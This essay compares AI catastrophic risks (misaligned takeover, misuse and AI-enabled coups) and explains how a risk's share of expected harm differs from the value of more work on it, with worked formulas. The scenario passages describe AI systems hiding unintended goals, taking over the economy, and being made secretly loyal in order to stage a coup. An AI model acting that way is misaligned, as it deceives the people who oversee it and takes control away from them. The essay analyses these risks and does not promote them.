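# Confusing how neglected an AI risk is with how likely it is

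## Two different questions about an AI risk

Researchers and officials who study catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI) usually sort them by cause. AI systems might take control away from humans, people might use AI to kill on a vast scale, or a small group might use AI to seize power. Anyone comparing these risks can ask how much of the total expected harm comes from each, and how much one more researcher or dollar would reduce that harm. A risk can rank high on one question and low on the other, because the value of extra work also depends on how many people are already doing it and whether it helps. Writers sometimes answer one question in words that readers take as an answer to the other.

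### Three ways AI could cause a catastrophe

In a misaligned takeover, AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend gain lasting control over humanity's future. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes one way this could happen. Developers build a system that can do roughly human-level work, and they run hundreds of millions of copies because its labour is so valuable. The original system hid a goal that nobody meant to give it, so every copy has the same goal. The copies earn money, do research and come to run much of the economy. By the time they act openly, switching them off could bring the economy down. People might survive, but they would have permanently lost the power to decide what happens next.

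Governments more often use the term "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written for policymakers by more than 100 independent experts, uses it for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. This is a little broader than misaligned takeover, because people could lose control without any AI system trying to take it.

Misuse means deliberately using AI to cause a catastrophe. For example, a small group might want to start a pandemic but lack the skill. They could use an AI design tool to alter a virus so that it spreads faster and escapes immunity, get help with the laboratory work from a chatbot, and release the result. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* ranks biological weapons as the top concern in this category. It treats cyberattacks as unlikely to threaten humanity's existence by themselves, though they could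 open the way to other weapons. Official documents often use "malicious use" for a much broader category that includes fraud and fake videos, so a figure for "misuse" may cover far more than catastrophes.

AI-enabled human takeover, which some writers call extreme power concentration, means that a person or small group uses AI to seize lasting, unaccountable power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even a dictator today needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse an order. AI that replaces them removes that check. In one of the paper's scenarios, the head of an AI company tells its AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to the boss. Each generation builds the next in the same way, until secretly loyal systems control a country's military robots and carry out a coup. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*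 describes two routes besides a coup. A company or country might grow so rich that existing institutions no longer constrain it, or might gain so much influence over information that nobody can organise against it.

The three overlap. For example, a coup leader might seize a country using AI systems that only seem loyal, and then lose it to them. Davidson and colleagues discuss this case, and anyone dividing up the total has to decide where to count it.

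### Probability, expected harm and the margin

A probability is how likely an outcome is, usually within some period. Expected harm is that probability multiplied by how bad the outcome would be. A 10% chance of an accident that kills 100 people has an expected harm of 10 deaths, the same as an accident certain to kill 10. A risk's share is its expected harm divided by the total for all the risks being compared. If three risks have expected harms of 60, 30 and 10 deaths, their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. A risk allocation is a set of these shares, whether someone publishes it as a table or mentions it in an interview.

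A risk's share of the total expected harm doesn't show how large that total is. The same split of 60, 30 and 10 percent could describe a world where AI is very dangerous or one where it is nearly safe. A risk's share of expected harm also doesn't equal its share of the probability unless all the outcomes are equally bad.

In economics, "the margin" refers to the next unit of something, given the amount already there. The marginal value of work on a risk is the harm that one more person or dollar would avert, on top of what everybody else is doing. This is the quantity that matters to most people deciding where to work or spend money, because they have only one career or one budget to add.

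Marginal value is hard to estimate directly, so people often break it into importance, neglectedness and tractability. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by 80,000 Hours, credits the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving with creating this framework and calls the factors scale, neglectedness and solvability.

A problem's importance is how much better the world would be if somebody solved it. For a catastrophe that has not happened, expected harm is the natural measure.

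Neglectedness is how little effort a problem currently gets. It matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first, leaving harder and more expensive ones. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives an example from global health. In the 2000s, wider vaccination in Sub-Saharan Africa could have saved a child's life for about $300 in today's money. Large organisations then took up most of that work, and the cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000 per life. The cost rose because fewer cheap opportunities were left, not because vaccines became less effective. As a rule of thumb, if two problems are similar in size and one receives ten times the resources, progress on that one is roughly ten times harder.

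Tractability is how much progress extra work on a problem would make. One way to judge it is to ask what fraction of the problem would go away if the work on it doubled. 80,000 Hours uses ageing to show that an important, neglected problem may still be intractable. Ageing is behind almost two thirds of the world's ill health, yet very few institutes study how to prevent its causes, partly because many scientists believe the problem is very hard to solve. Neglect is a reason to work on a problem only when other people have ignored it for bad reasons.

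The three factors roughly multiply, so a low value for one can cancel a high value for another. Probability affects the result only through importance. The number of people working on a risk is used to judge its neglectedness, and you can't infer from that number alone how likely the catastrophe is.

### The mistake in both directions

The quantities can differ widely, as an example with two diseases shows. Suppose disease A kills 9,800 people a year in some country, and hospitals, charities and drug companies already spend billions on it. Disease B kills 200 people a year, and nobody pays for the cheap pill that cures it. Another million dollars would save perhaps two lives if added to the already large research programme for disease A, but would save all 200 if it bought the pill for every patient with disease B.

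Disease A causes 98% of the deaths, but the next million spent on disease B would do a hundred times as much good as the same amount spent on disease A. A health minister would want to know both facts.

Suppose a donor reads a charity's honest appeal for disease B, which argues that no other gift would save so many lives, and comes away believing that disease B must be a leading killer. People make the same mistake about an AI risk when they conclude that it must be likely because it deserves more work. A second donor looks up the death figures, sees that disease A causes 98% of the deaths, and sends the million there, which saves 198 fewer lives than sending it to disease B. The equivalent mistake about AI is to assume that the next person should work on a risk because it makes up most of the total.

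The example is deliberately lopsided, and the smaller problem is not always the better choice. If disease B had no treatment and no promising research, its neglect would be no reason to fund it, and the million dollars should go to disease A. Even with the pill, disease B is the better choice only for the first million dollars. After that, every patient has the medicine and the next gift should go to disease A, although the number of people disease A kills has barely changed.

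Both mistakes are easy to make about AI. A researcher argues that far too few people work on human takeover, and a listener concludes that it is the most probable catastrophe. Another researcher attributes most of the total risk to misaligned takeover, and a student concludes that every newcomer should study misalignment, however many people already do. Listeners can misinterpret a specialist in biological weapons in either way too. Everyday words add to the confusion, since "serious", "pressing" and "a top priority" can describe the size of a danger or the case for working on it. Expert surveys also use different questions, and an answer about "concern" may reflect how likely a scenario is, how disastrous it would be, or both.

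Each mistake is close to something true. If everything else is equal, it is better to work on a larger risk, which is why importance is one of the three factors. Neglect can also make a catastrophe more likely when it leaves open a gap that somebody would otherwise have closed. But that is a causal claim, and it needs evidence about the gap, not just a low headcount.

### A case where the two stay apart

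When Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar released their report in April 2025, they presented AI-enabled coups as "comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected". This phrase correctly separates the size of the danger from how much effort it receives. A reader can accept either claim and dispute the other. For example, someone who thinks coups are a much smaller danger than AI takeover can still agree that very few people work on them.

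Davidson separated the two a few months later in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Asked where coups rank among the dangers of advanced AI, Davidson put them "maybe second behind AI takeover" in importance, but ahead of AI takeover on the margin once neglectedness was counted as well. The two rankings are consistent because only the second takes neglectedness into account. A listener who remembered only the second would wrongly report that Davidson considers a coup the greater danger.

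The interview also contains an argument about importance that doesn't rely on neglect. Davidson ranked coups above AI-assisted biological attacks by terrorists, while admitting to not having thought much about the comparison. Davidson's reasons were that few people want to kill everyone, and that it should not be very hard to keep the necessary AI systems from them while defences improve. By contrast, many people want more power, some of them will by default control advanced AI, and once in charge they could hold on for a very long time. These reasons concern motive, opportunity and how long the damage would last, not how many people work on either problem. A reader may find them weak, since they come with no numbers and the point about terrorists depends on defences arriving in time, but they are the right kind of reasons for a claim about importance.

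According to the report's announcement, neglect would still make the case for working on human takeover strong even if it were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. Whether that is right depends on how likely and how tractable each risk is, and on how much effort each already gets. If the two are equally likely and equally tractable, then by the rule of thumb about resources, the next person would do as much good working on human takeover as on AI takeover if human takeover gets a tenth as much effort, and more good if it gets less. That would be a reason to work on human takeover, but its expected harm would still be about a tenth of that from AI takeover.

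### Who relies on these figures

Funders use risk allocations as one factor in deciding what to support. A funder that split its budget in proportion to the shares would give most of the money to the largest risk, funding even the fortieth-best project there while good first projects on other risks got nothing. The opposite mistake, reading "neglected" as "likely", does harm more slowly. A problem can stop being neglected as money arrives, as gradually happened with childhood vaccines after the 1990s. A funder making this mistake would have no reason to notice the change, and might keep funding work that others already covered.

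People choosing careers meet this problem in ranked lists. In mid-2026 the website of 80,000 Hours listed loss of control and extreme power concentration among its "core problems" and catastrophic misuse among its "emerging priorities". The core problems also include factory farming and global health, which are happening now, so the list cannot be a forecast. Nor does a high place on it settle what a given person should do. 80,000 Hours counts extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems but advises most people, for now, to bear it in mind rather than work on it directly, partly because clumsy efforts could backfire. A graduate who reads a share as career advice may spend years on work that somebody else would have done anyway. Reading career advice as a forecast can lead a graduate to misjudge which dangers to watch for, even if the job they choose is a good one.

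Policymakers need both quantities, for different decisions. How strict a law should be and whether to prepare for an emergency depend on how likely and how bad the outcome is. Shares are little help with those decisions because they leave out the total. Where to spend new research money depends on what companies, charities and other governments already pay for. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose audience includes governments, lists the severity of the main risks separately from which of them require priority response. It recommends quick containment for harms that are frequent and spread fast, and testing before deployment for those that may be impossible to reverse. A minister who confuses the two quantities could write strict rules for a risk when people had only said that too few researchers worked on it, or could leave a small, cheap programme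 unfunded because the risk it addresses ranked third in a table.

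## Estimating a risk's share of the expected harm

A risk's share of the expected harm depends partly on choices a forecaster makes before estimating any probability. The forecaster has to decide which outcome counts as the harm, over what period, how bad each version of it would be, and which cause to blame when several combine. Two forecasters who agree on every event's probability can still report different shares if they choose differently.

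### The formula

Write p_i for the probability of risk i, and h_i for the harm it would do if it happened. Then

share of risk i = (p_i × h_i) ÷ (p_1 × h_1 + p_2 × h_2 + … + p_n × h_n)

where n is the number of risks in the comparison. Suppose a forecaster gives misaligned takeover a probability of 12%, AI-enabled human takeover 6% and misuse 2%, and thinks all three would be equally bad. The h terms cancel, and the shares are 12/20, 6/20 and 2/20, or 60%, 30% and 10%.

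Only the ratios between the harms affect the result, so the forecaster needs to know how much worse one way of losing the whole future is than another, but not how bad losing it would be. A risk's share can also change when nothing about that risk has changed, because the denominator includes every risk. If the forecaster raises the probability of misuse from 2% to 12%, misaligned takeover's share falls from 60% to 40%, though its probability is still 12%.

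The probability of one risk isn't enough to calculate its share of the expected harm. In 2026 Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the chance of AI takeover within the next ten years at about 35%. If other AI catastrophes add 5 percentage points to that, takeover makes up 88% of the total probability, but if they add 35 points, it makes up only half. Shlegeris also called takeover the main reason to expect deaths on a massive scale in the next decade, which ranks it first for deaths but doesn't show by how much.

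An estimate of the total risk from AI also doesn't show how much each individual risk contributes. The number people quote most often is p(doom), which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) defines as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Someone whose p(doom) is 20% might attribute nearly all of it to misaligned AI, or very little.

### Choosing the outcome and the period

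In April 2023 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had earlier led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, published a set of guesses about how AI might go wrong. They make a good example because he gave probabilities for two outcomes and broke both down. The figures below are in percentage points and cover the ten years after people build AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, assuming realistic efforts at prevention.

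| Outcome | AI takeover | Mass death without takeover | Other permanent damage | Total | Takeover's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" | 22 | 9 | 15 | 46 | 48% |
| Most humans die | 11 | 9 | 0 | 20 | 55% |

The 9 points cover causes such as a more destructive war or terrorism, and the 15 points cover futures in which people survive but go badly wrong in some other way, such as by driving themselves crazy or creating a permanent dystopia.

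On the same day, Christiano's estimates gave takeover 48% of the risk of a ruined future and 55% of the risk of mass death. Changing the outcome from a ruined future to mass death halves takeover's points, because Christiano thought that about half of takeovers would leave most people alive. It also removes all 15 points of other damage, so the total shrinks by a larger proportion and takeover's share rises. Christiano warned that the numbers had only half a significant figure and might be 33% one day and 66% another, so a gap of seven points means little. Still, the gap comes entirely from the choice of outcome, since Christiano's opinion didn't change between the two rows.

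Christiano's 22% for takeover and 20% for most humans dying can't simply be added, because both include the same 11 points for takeovers that kill most people. To avoid counting those points twice, the total of 46% includes only the other 9 points of the 20%, which are for most humans dying without a takeover.

The choice of outcome can matter much more for human takeover. A permanent dictatorship that killed few people would count fully as a ruined future but hardly at all as mass death. Someone who divides up only deaths therefore gives most human takeovers a low share before considering how likely they are. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a forum post from August 2026, notes that some people use "doom" to mean only extinction, while others include a stable dictatorship like the one in George Orwell's *1984*.

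The same post averages forecasts of different outcomes. Its author first estimated a 42.22% chance of doom, then gave that estimate 40% of the weight and a median forecast of 0.88% from superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, the other 60%. But the superforecasters were estimating the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, which is much less severe than extinction and excludes a bloodless dictatorship. The average, 17.42%, isn't clearly the probability of either outcome, and dividing it by cause would carry that problem into each risk's share.

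Some people measure harm as the lost value of the future instead. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, Christiano guessed that a failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. He said this figure did not assume the failure would happen, and that the loss from a complete failure would be close to 100%. The 10–20% is therefore an expected harm, with probability and severity already multiplied together. A reader who took it for a probability and multiplied it by a severity would discount the harm twice.

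A risk's share of the expected harm depends on the period counted, because the risks may not begin at the same time. If AI can help a small group build a biological weapon several years before it can take over a country, misuse will account for a larger share of the expected harm over the next five years than over the next fifty. Estimates also start from different points. Shlegeris counted ten years from 2026, while Christiano counted ten years from the arrival of powerful AI.

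Even with the same starting point, a cut-off can leave out part of a risk. Christiano's 11 points for deaths from takeover exclude people whom the AI systems kill after the ten years end. If these later deaths added 3 points and nothing else changed, takeover's share of mass death would be 14 out of 23, or 61%. *We made a map of the doom debate* (Herrington, 2026) presents an online tool where users label their forecast with a danger, such as an existential catastrophe or the release of a biological weapon, and a timeframe, such as 30 years. Anyone comparing two forecasts can then see whether they cover the same danger and period.

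### Deciding how bad each outcome would be

When the harm is deaths, severity is the fraction of people who would die. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, roughly estimates that a misaligned AI takeover would kill about half of all living people in expectation, with a 25% chance of human extinction.

Greenblatt considers three ways AI systems might kill people. They might do it to win or keep power, they might actively want people dead, which Greenblatt thinks unlikely, or they might expand industry so fast that Earth becomes uninhabitable, for instance by boiling the oceans. Industrial expansion would kill everyone if the AI systems didn't care about humans at all, but keeping people alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually use, so even a very slight preference for human survival might be enough to prevent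 this. Greenblatt puts extinction from all causes at 25%. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die, which adds roughly 25 percentage points and brings the expected share of people killed to about half.

That agrees with Christiano, who put the chance of takeover at 22% and the chance of a takeover in which most people die at 11%. But another writer, who compared results with Greenblatt's, put the severity at about 89%. At that severity, Christiano's 22% chance of takeover would give 19.6 percentage points of expected deaths, against 9 from other causes. Takeover's share would rise from 55% to 69%, even though the estimated chance of takeover had not changed.

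Severity is even harder to judge when the harm is the lost value of the future. The largest disagreement is over whether a takeover by a human or by an AI system would be worse. Davidson, who co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups, set out the case that a human takeover would be worse in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. Developers train AI systems to be honest and kind, and can watch their behaviour far more closely than anyone watches a growing child, whereas evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty. A person willing to seize the world is also likely to be unusually ruthless, and might be sadistic or vengeful, which seems less likely of an AI system. Davidson also expects that an AI system capable of taking over would make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human would.

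Davidson also gave strong reasons to doubt this. An AI takeover would be evidence that training had failed, so the system that took over would probably have worse values than a typical system. People also know much less about what future AI systems might value than about what humans value, so there is a greater chance that those values are terrible. And developers may come to train AI systems mostly on automated tasks that reward success, with little training in kindness. In the end, Davidson only leaned towards the view that AI takeover would be less bad.

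A few months later, when announcing the coup report, Davidson considered the opposite possibility, that human takeover might be only a tenth as bad as AI takeover. The table shows how each view changes the shares of expected harm for the forecaster who gave the three risks probabilities of 12%, 6% and 2%. Davidson never said how much worse human takeover might be, so "twice as bad" is just an example. In every case, the table assumes misuse is as bad as misaligned takeover.

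| How bad human takeover is, compared with misaligned takeover | Misaligned takeover | Human takeover | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as bad | 46% | 46% | 8% |
| Equally bad | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| A tenth as bad | 82% | 4% | 14% |

Human takeover has a 6% probability in both rows, but its share of the expected harm is tied for largest in the top row and is the smallest in the bottom row. Its share falls below that of misuse if human takeover is less than a third as bad as the other two risks.

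Much of the disagreement over which row is right is about what makes a future good, so better forecasting would not settle it. Someone who thinks almost any future run by humans is worth having will give human takeover a low severity, while someone who fears a cruel ruler with unlimited power may choose a severity above one, or even think the result would be worse than extinction. Reasonable people disagree about severity by a factor of ten or more, so a forecaster who publishes shares of expected harm without the severities used to calculate them omits what may be the most important assumption.

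### Deciding which cause gets the credit

Advanced AI might speed up everything else, including wars. In the interview with Filan, Christiano imagined AI compressing hundreds of years of change into a couple of years, ending in a nuclear war. People might then blame AI for the war. But Christiano compared this to calling nuclear war a risk of the industrial revolution, which would be a reasonable way to classify risks and would make a great many of them count as AI risks.

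This choice can greatly change the figures from 2023. Christiano wrote then that if AI sped up the world and something else killed everyone shortly afterwards, "I wouldn't call this 'from AI'". A strict count might therefore exclude some of the 24 percentage points that are not takeover. Excluding half of them would raise takeover's share of the ruined futures from 48% to 65%, and excluding them all would raise it to 100%, although takeover would be no more likely than before.

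Another difficulty is the boundary between misuse and misalignment. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo (2024), then at OpenAI, proposed that researchers drop it. He argued that as AI systems become more independent, people will misuse them by telling them to do something harmful on their own. Apart from that instruction, this will look much like an AI system doing the same thing for its own reasons. Many defences are also similar. For example, finding out whether an AI system will suddenly turn against its users is close to finding out whether somebody has planted a hidden trigger in it.

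Ngo would instead talk about "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AI systems trying to grab power illegitimately, and sort them by size, from terrorist groups up to much larger actors. A coalition's size can matter more than who is in charge of it. Releasing powerful AI models openly looks reckless if the danger is terrorists making biological weapons, but it might help if the danger is governments making them, because governments will have the AI anyway and everybody else needs it for defence.

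This is a good argument for planning defences together, but a weaker one for merging the categories in a risk allocation. Ngo claimed that people doing technical and governance work usually don't need to know whether humans or AI systems are in charge of a coalition. People estimating harm may need to know, because Davidson's comparison depends on who ends up in control. A forecaster who merges the categories also has to assign them the same severity.

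Some catastrophes would have no main cause. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), by the computer scientist Barak, describes several overlapping ways AI could go very badly, including misuse, loss of control and concentration of power. Barak guesses that if things do go badly, the most likely explanation is a "hot mess" in which many smaller problems combine.

In one example, people blame AI for widespread job losses, and public anger slows the building of data centres. Terrorists use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The US government panics and reserves new models for national security and for the companies that make them. Rumours spread about how powerful these hidden models are, fed by one or two cases in which they acted in the outside world without permission. China begins a secret programme of its own. Eventually one country thinks it has a temporary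 lead and attacks. Specialists in misuse, misalignment and concentrated power could each point to a moment when their own subject was decisive.

How the forecaster counts such mixtures can change the shares a great deal. Suppose that out of every ten equally bad AI catastrophes, four would involve only misaligned takeover, one only misuse, one only human takeover, and four all three. If the mixtures get their own row, misaligned takeover's share is 40%. If the forecaster splits each mixture equally between its causes, the share is 53%. If every catastrophe involving misalignment counts in full, the figure is 80%, but misuse and human takeover then get 50% each, so the figures add up to 180% and are no longer shares.

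Assigning every catastrophe to exactly one category can prevent double counting. *We made a map of the Doom Debate*, a companion to the post introducing Herrington's tool, explains how the tool does this with a tree of mutually exclusive branches that together cover every possibility. The user first estimates how likely AI is to make the catastrophe more probable, then whether the danger comes mainly from one dominant AI system or from several. However, the branches don't match the usual three risks. An AI system that dominates human decisions and one that puts dangerous weapons in the hands of a rogue nation both belong under a single dominant AI, so the tree gives no separate share for misuse. Exclusive categories ensure that the shares add up to the total, but someone still has to decide which category each mixed case belongs in.

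One cause of harm can also change the likelihood of another. One reader of the coup report's announcement argued that a human takeover might prevent an AI takeover by ending the race between AI developers. Another replied that a coup leader would have to rely on AI systems to seize power, which would make it easy for misaligned systems to keep it. If the first reader is right, preventing every coup would remove less than human takeover's full share of the harm, because an AI takeover would happen in some of the cases where a coup was prevented. The harm avoided by eliminating a cause may be larger or smaller than the share a forecaster attributes to it.

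### More recent estimates

In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone. One reviewer put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%, and the chance that people use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at about 8%. On those figures, misaligned AI accounts for about a quarter of the total probability, about half its share on Christiano's figures. The reviewer didn't divide the other three quarters between misuse and human takeover.

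The 2.6% comes from multiplying five guesses. The reviewer gave a 90% chance that somebody builds superintelligent AI agents, 30% that ordinary training fails to make them safe, 30% that more sophisticated methods also fail, 40% that no frightening near miss leads people to shut the systems down, and 80% that the AI could then succeed. If the chance that ordinary training fails were 50% instead of 30%, the result would be 4.3%, and misaligned AI's share would rise from 25% to 35%. The reviewer also thought most of the future's value is likely to be lost in worlds where humanity survives but life is much less good than it could have been. If harm is measured as lost value, both the 2.6% and the 8% could leave out most of it.

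In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 20% chance that the first AI systems humans couldn't stop from eliminating them will want to do so. If those systems don't eliminate humanity, he gives a 30% chance that something else permanently limits what humanity can achieve. That 30% applies only to the remaining 80% of cases, so it adds 24 percentage points, for a total of 44. AI systems that want to eliminate humanity account for 20 of those 44 points, or about 45% of the total. Comparing 20 with 30 without this adjustment would give 40%.

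The 24 points include AI systems that are only partly misaligned, AI that serves a regime with abhorrent values, and a nuclear war or an engineered plague on the way to superintelligence. Alexander thinks most successful coups would probably turn out fine, because a completely secure dictator in a world of plenty would have little reason to be brutal. Those coups presumably aren't in the 24 points, which cover only permanent losses. Anyone who then counted human takeover at a tenth of its harm because most dictators would be harmless would be discounting twice for the same reason.

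Alexander's 45% and the 48% from Christiano's figures are very close but measure different things. Christiano's figure includes takeovers by AI systems that would leave people alive, whereas Alexander's 20 points cover only systems whose goal is to eliminate humanity. If a third of Alexander's other 24 points came from partly misaligned AI, the share for all misaligned AI would be 64%.

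## Calculating what extra effort on a risk is worth

A risk's share of the expected harm measures only its importance. A formula that combines this share with neglectedness and tractability shows how neglected a risk must be to make up for a smaller share, and when people should stop moving from one risk to another.

### The three-factor formula

80,000 Hours writes the value of an extra unit of effort, such as a dollar or a year of somebody's work, as three fractions multiplied together:

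good done per extra unit = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in effort) × (% increase in effort ÷ extra unit)

The fractions stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Multiplying them cancels the percentage of the problem solved and the percentage increase in effort, because each appears on the bottom of one fraction and the top of the next. The result is the good done per extra unit of effort, which is the marginal value.

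Suppose 200 people work on a problem, and solving all of it would save 10,000 lives, or 100 lives for each 1% solved. Suppose also that a 1% increase in effort solves 0.1% of the problem. Adding one person to the 200 increases effort by 0.5%, so that person saves 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 lives. If 2,000 people were already working on the problem and nothing else changed, one more would increase effort by only 0.05% and save half a life.

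Tractability was the hardest factor to put a number on. 80,000 Hours at first scored it by qualitative judgement, and later redefined it as the percentage of a problem that people could expect to solve by doubling the resources. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, derived much the same formula by asking whether a lone funder should spend a dollar on research now or a year later. Let G be the gain from having the solution a year sooner, z the total spent on the problem so far, and k a constant for how easy the problem is to solve. A dollar spent now is worth k × G ÷ z, where G is importance, k is tractability and 1 ÷ z is neglectedness. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the three factors, and took the match as some evidence that they are sound.

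In a later talk, Cotton-Barratt (2016) preferred the word "uncrowdedness" to "neglectedness", because people sometimes call an area neglected when they mean that it should get more resources. That is a conclusion about marginal value, whereas neglectedness in the formula depends only on how much effort the area already gets.

Tractability can cause a similar error. An estimate of how tractable a problem is on the margin already reflects how few people work on it, so multiplying that estimate by neglectedness counts the neglect twice. *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care* suggests asking how tractable the problem would be if nobody were working on it, or how tractable it is compared with equally neglected problems.

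### Logarithmic returns

The three-fraction formula is true by definition, however effort and results are related. Using it to predict anything requires an assumption about that relation, usually that results grow with the logarithm of effort. Each doubling of effort then solves the same fraction of the problem, so going from 100 workers to 200 achieves as much as going from 200 to 400, with half as many new people.

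Write S for a risk's share of the expected harm, k for its tractability and x for the effort it gets. Then

harm averted = S × k × ln(x) + a constant

where ln is the natural logarithm. The slope of ln(x) is 1 ÷ x, so one more unit of effort averts about

marginal value = S × k ÷ x

or share times tractability divided by present effort. Here k is the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in effort would solve. A doubling solves about 0.69 times k, because ln(2) is 0.69, so asking about a doubling gives a figure roughly 30% lower. This doesn't affect a comparison between risks as long as the forecaster asks the same question about each.

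The case for the logarithm rests on uncertainty about how much effort a problem needs. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, also by Cotton-Barratt, describes a problem that people solve completely once their total effort reaches some threshold. Often nobody knows even the order of magnitude of that threshold. If it is as likely to lie between 100 and 200 worker-years as between 200 and 400, each doubling of effort adds the same amount to the chance of success.

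Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, extends the argument to whole fields. Suppose a field contains ten problems that take about a year each, ten that take about ten years and ten that take about a century, and solving the harder ones brings no more benefit on average. If people start with the easiest, each tenfold increase in effort adds a similar benefit. Cotton-Barratt found roughly this pattern in data that included drug approvals and the history of research.

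Logarithmic returns are only an approximation. Cotton-Barratt also modelled a field of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, with people working on all of them in parallel. If returns were logarithmic, doubling the total effort would halve the value of an extra unit. In this field, that value fell by a factor of only 1.4 as the total went from 1,000 units to 2,000, because fewer problems were left and each got more of the effort. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9. The approximation can also be poor when a field has barely begun, or when one discovery is worth far more than all the others, and either could be true of work on an AI risk.

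### Where the next worker should go

Suppose risk A accounts for 75% of the expected harm and has 900 people working on it, while risk B accounts for 25% and has 100. If the two are equally tractable, k is the same for both and we can leave it out of the comparison.

- Next worker on A: 75 ÷ 900 = 0.083
- Next worker on B: 25 ÷ 100 = 0.25

A causes three times as much harm as B but has nine times as many workers, so the next person does three times as much good by working on B.

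This advantage shrinks as workers move to B. Once B has 200 workers, another is worth only 0.125. The best division of all 1,000 workers is the one where moving one more person would gain nothing, so 75 ÷ (workers on A) must equal 25 ÷ (workers on B). That happens with 750 workers on A and 250 on B, when the next worker is worth 0.1 on either risk.

So the best final split is 75% to 25%, the same as the split of the harm. It depends on each risk's share of the harm, and on tractability when that differs between the risks. The present headcounts of 900 and 100 determine only which way people should move to reach that split.

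The table compares four ways of dividing the 1,000 workers. The figures are percentages of the total expected harm, before multiplying by tractability. If 1% more effort solved 0.1% of either problem, every figure in the last three columns would be a tenth as large.

| Workers on A | Workers on B | Value of next worker on A | Value of next worker on B | Harm averted, compared with 900 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
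| 900 | 100 | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 750 | 250 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 9.2 more |
| 500 | 500 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3.8 less |
| 250 | 750 | 0.30 | 0.033 | 45.7 less |

A is three times as dangerous as B, even though the next worker does three times as much good on B, so the best split is 750 workers on A and 250 on B. Someone who concluded that B was three times as dangerous would put 250 on A and 750 on B, which is much worse than leaving everybody where they were. Even an equal split does slightly worse than the original 900 and 100, although B was short of people.

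The opposite mistake is to send the next worker to A because it accounts for 75% of the harm, even though they would do only a third as much good there as on B. A subtler version is to divide new workers in proportion to each risk's share of the harm. If 100 people arrive and 75 go to A and 25 to B, they avert 11.6 units of harm. If all 100 go to B, they avert 17.3, about 50% more. The 75:25 split is right for the whole workforce, and new arrivals should follow it only once the whole workforce already does. If nobody on A can switch to B, the next 200 newcomers should all go to B, which would then have 300 people to A's 900. After that, one newcomer in four should go to B.

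In the 2016 talk, Cotton-Barratt suggested that individuals and small groups should usually ask where the next worker should go, while conversations about what society should do are often about how to divide the whole workforce. 80,000 Hours similarly advises large groups that coordinate their work to determine the ideal allocation of people and the direction in which the current allocation should move.

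The example holds the shares fixed, although successful work on a risk would lower its probability and therefore its share.

### When tractability differs

If B is only a third as tractable as A, the next worker on B is worth 0.25 ÷ 3 = 0.083, the same as on A. The best split is proportional to share times tractability, which is now 75 to 8.3, or 900 workers to 100. The allocation that looked badly lopsided is now the best one, only because of a different guess about how well extra work on B would go.

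Kwa (2022) argues in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* that the tractability of most problems worth considering should differ by no more than a factor of 100. Kwa's baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved if effort doubles. With logarithmic returns, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the effort, for the same 10% chance. Kwa thinks most solvable problems are easier than that. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would be almost solved after one doubling, and people rarely find such problems that are also large and neglected. A range of 100 rules out some extreme claims about tractability, but it easily allows for a threefold difference.

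Forethought, the research organisation that published Davidson's comparison of human and AI takeover, also published *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, which uses the three factors to compare preventing existential catastrophes with making the future better if humanity survives. The paper estimates that work on better futures is 10 to 100 times more neglected and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two roughly cancel. But these ranges are so wide that their combined effect could be anywhere from ten times in favour of better futures to ten times against. Forethought calls tractability the least certain of its estimates.

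The formula is much more sensitive to some guesses about tractability than to others. In Cotton-Barratt's 2014 model, k equals p ÷ ln(y ÷ z), where z is the effort so far and p is the chance of solving the problem by the time total effort reaches y. In its nuclear fusion example, the article assumes that the world spends $5 billion a year on research, that success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times its current level. Since ln(100) is about 4.6, each extra dollar brings an expected benefit of 0.5 × 1,000 ÷ (5 × 4.6), or about $22.

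If reaching that 50% chance took 10,000 times present spending instead of 100, the return would only halve, to $11. But if the chance of success at 100 times present spending were 0.5% instead of 50%, the return would fall to 22 cents. A forecaster can therefore be badly wrong about how much work a solution needs without changing the result much, but needs to be roughly right about whether a solution is possible at all.

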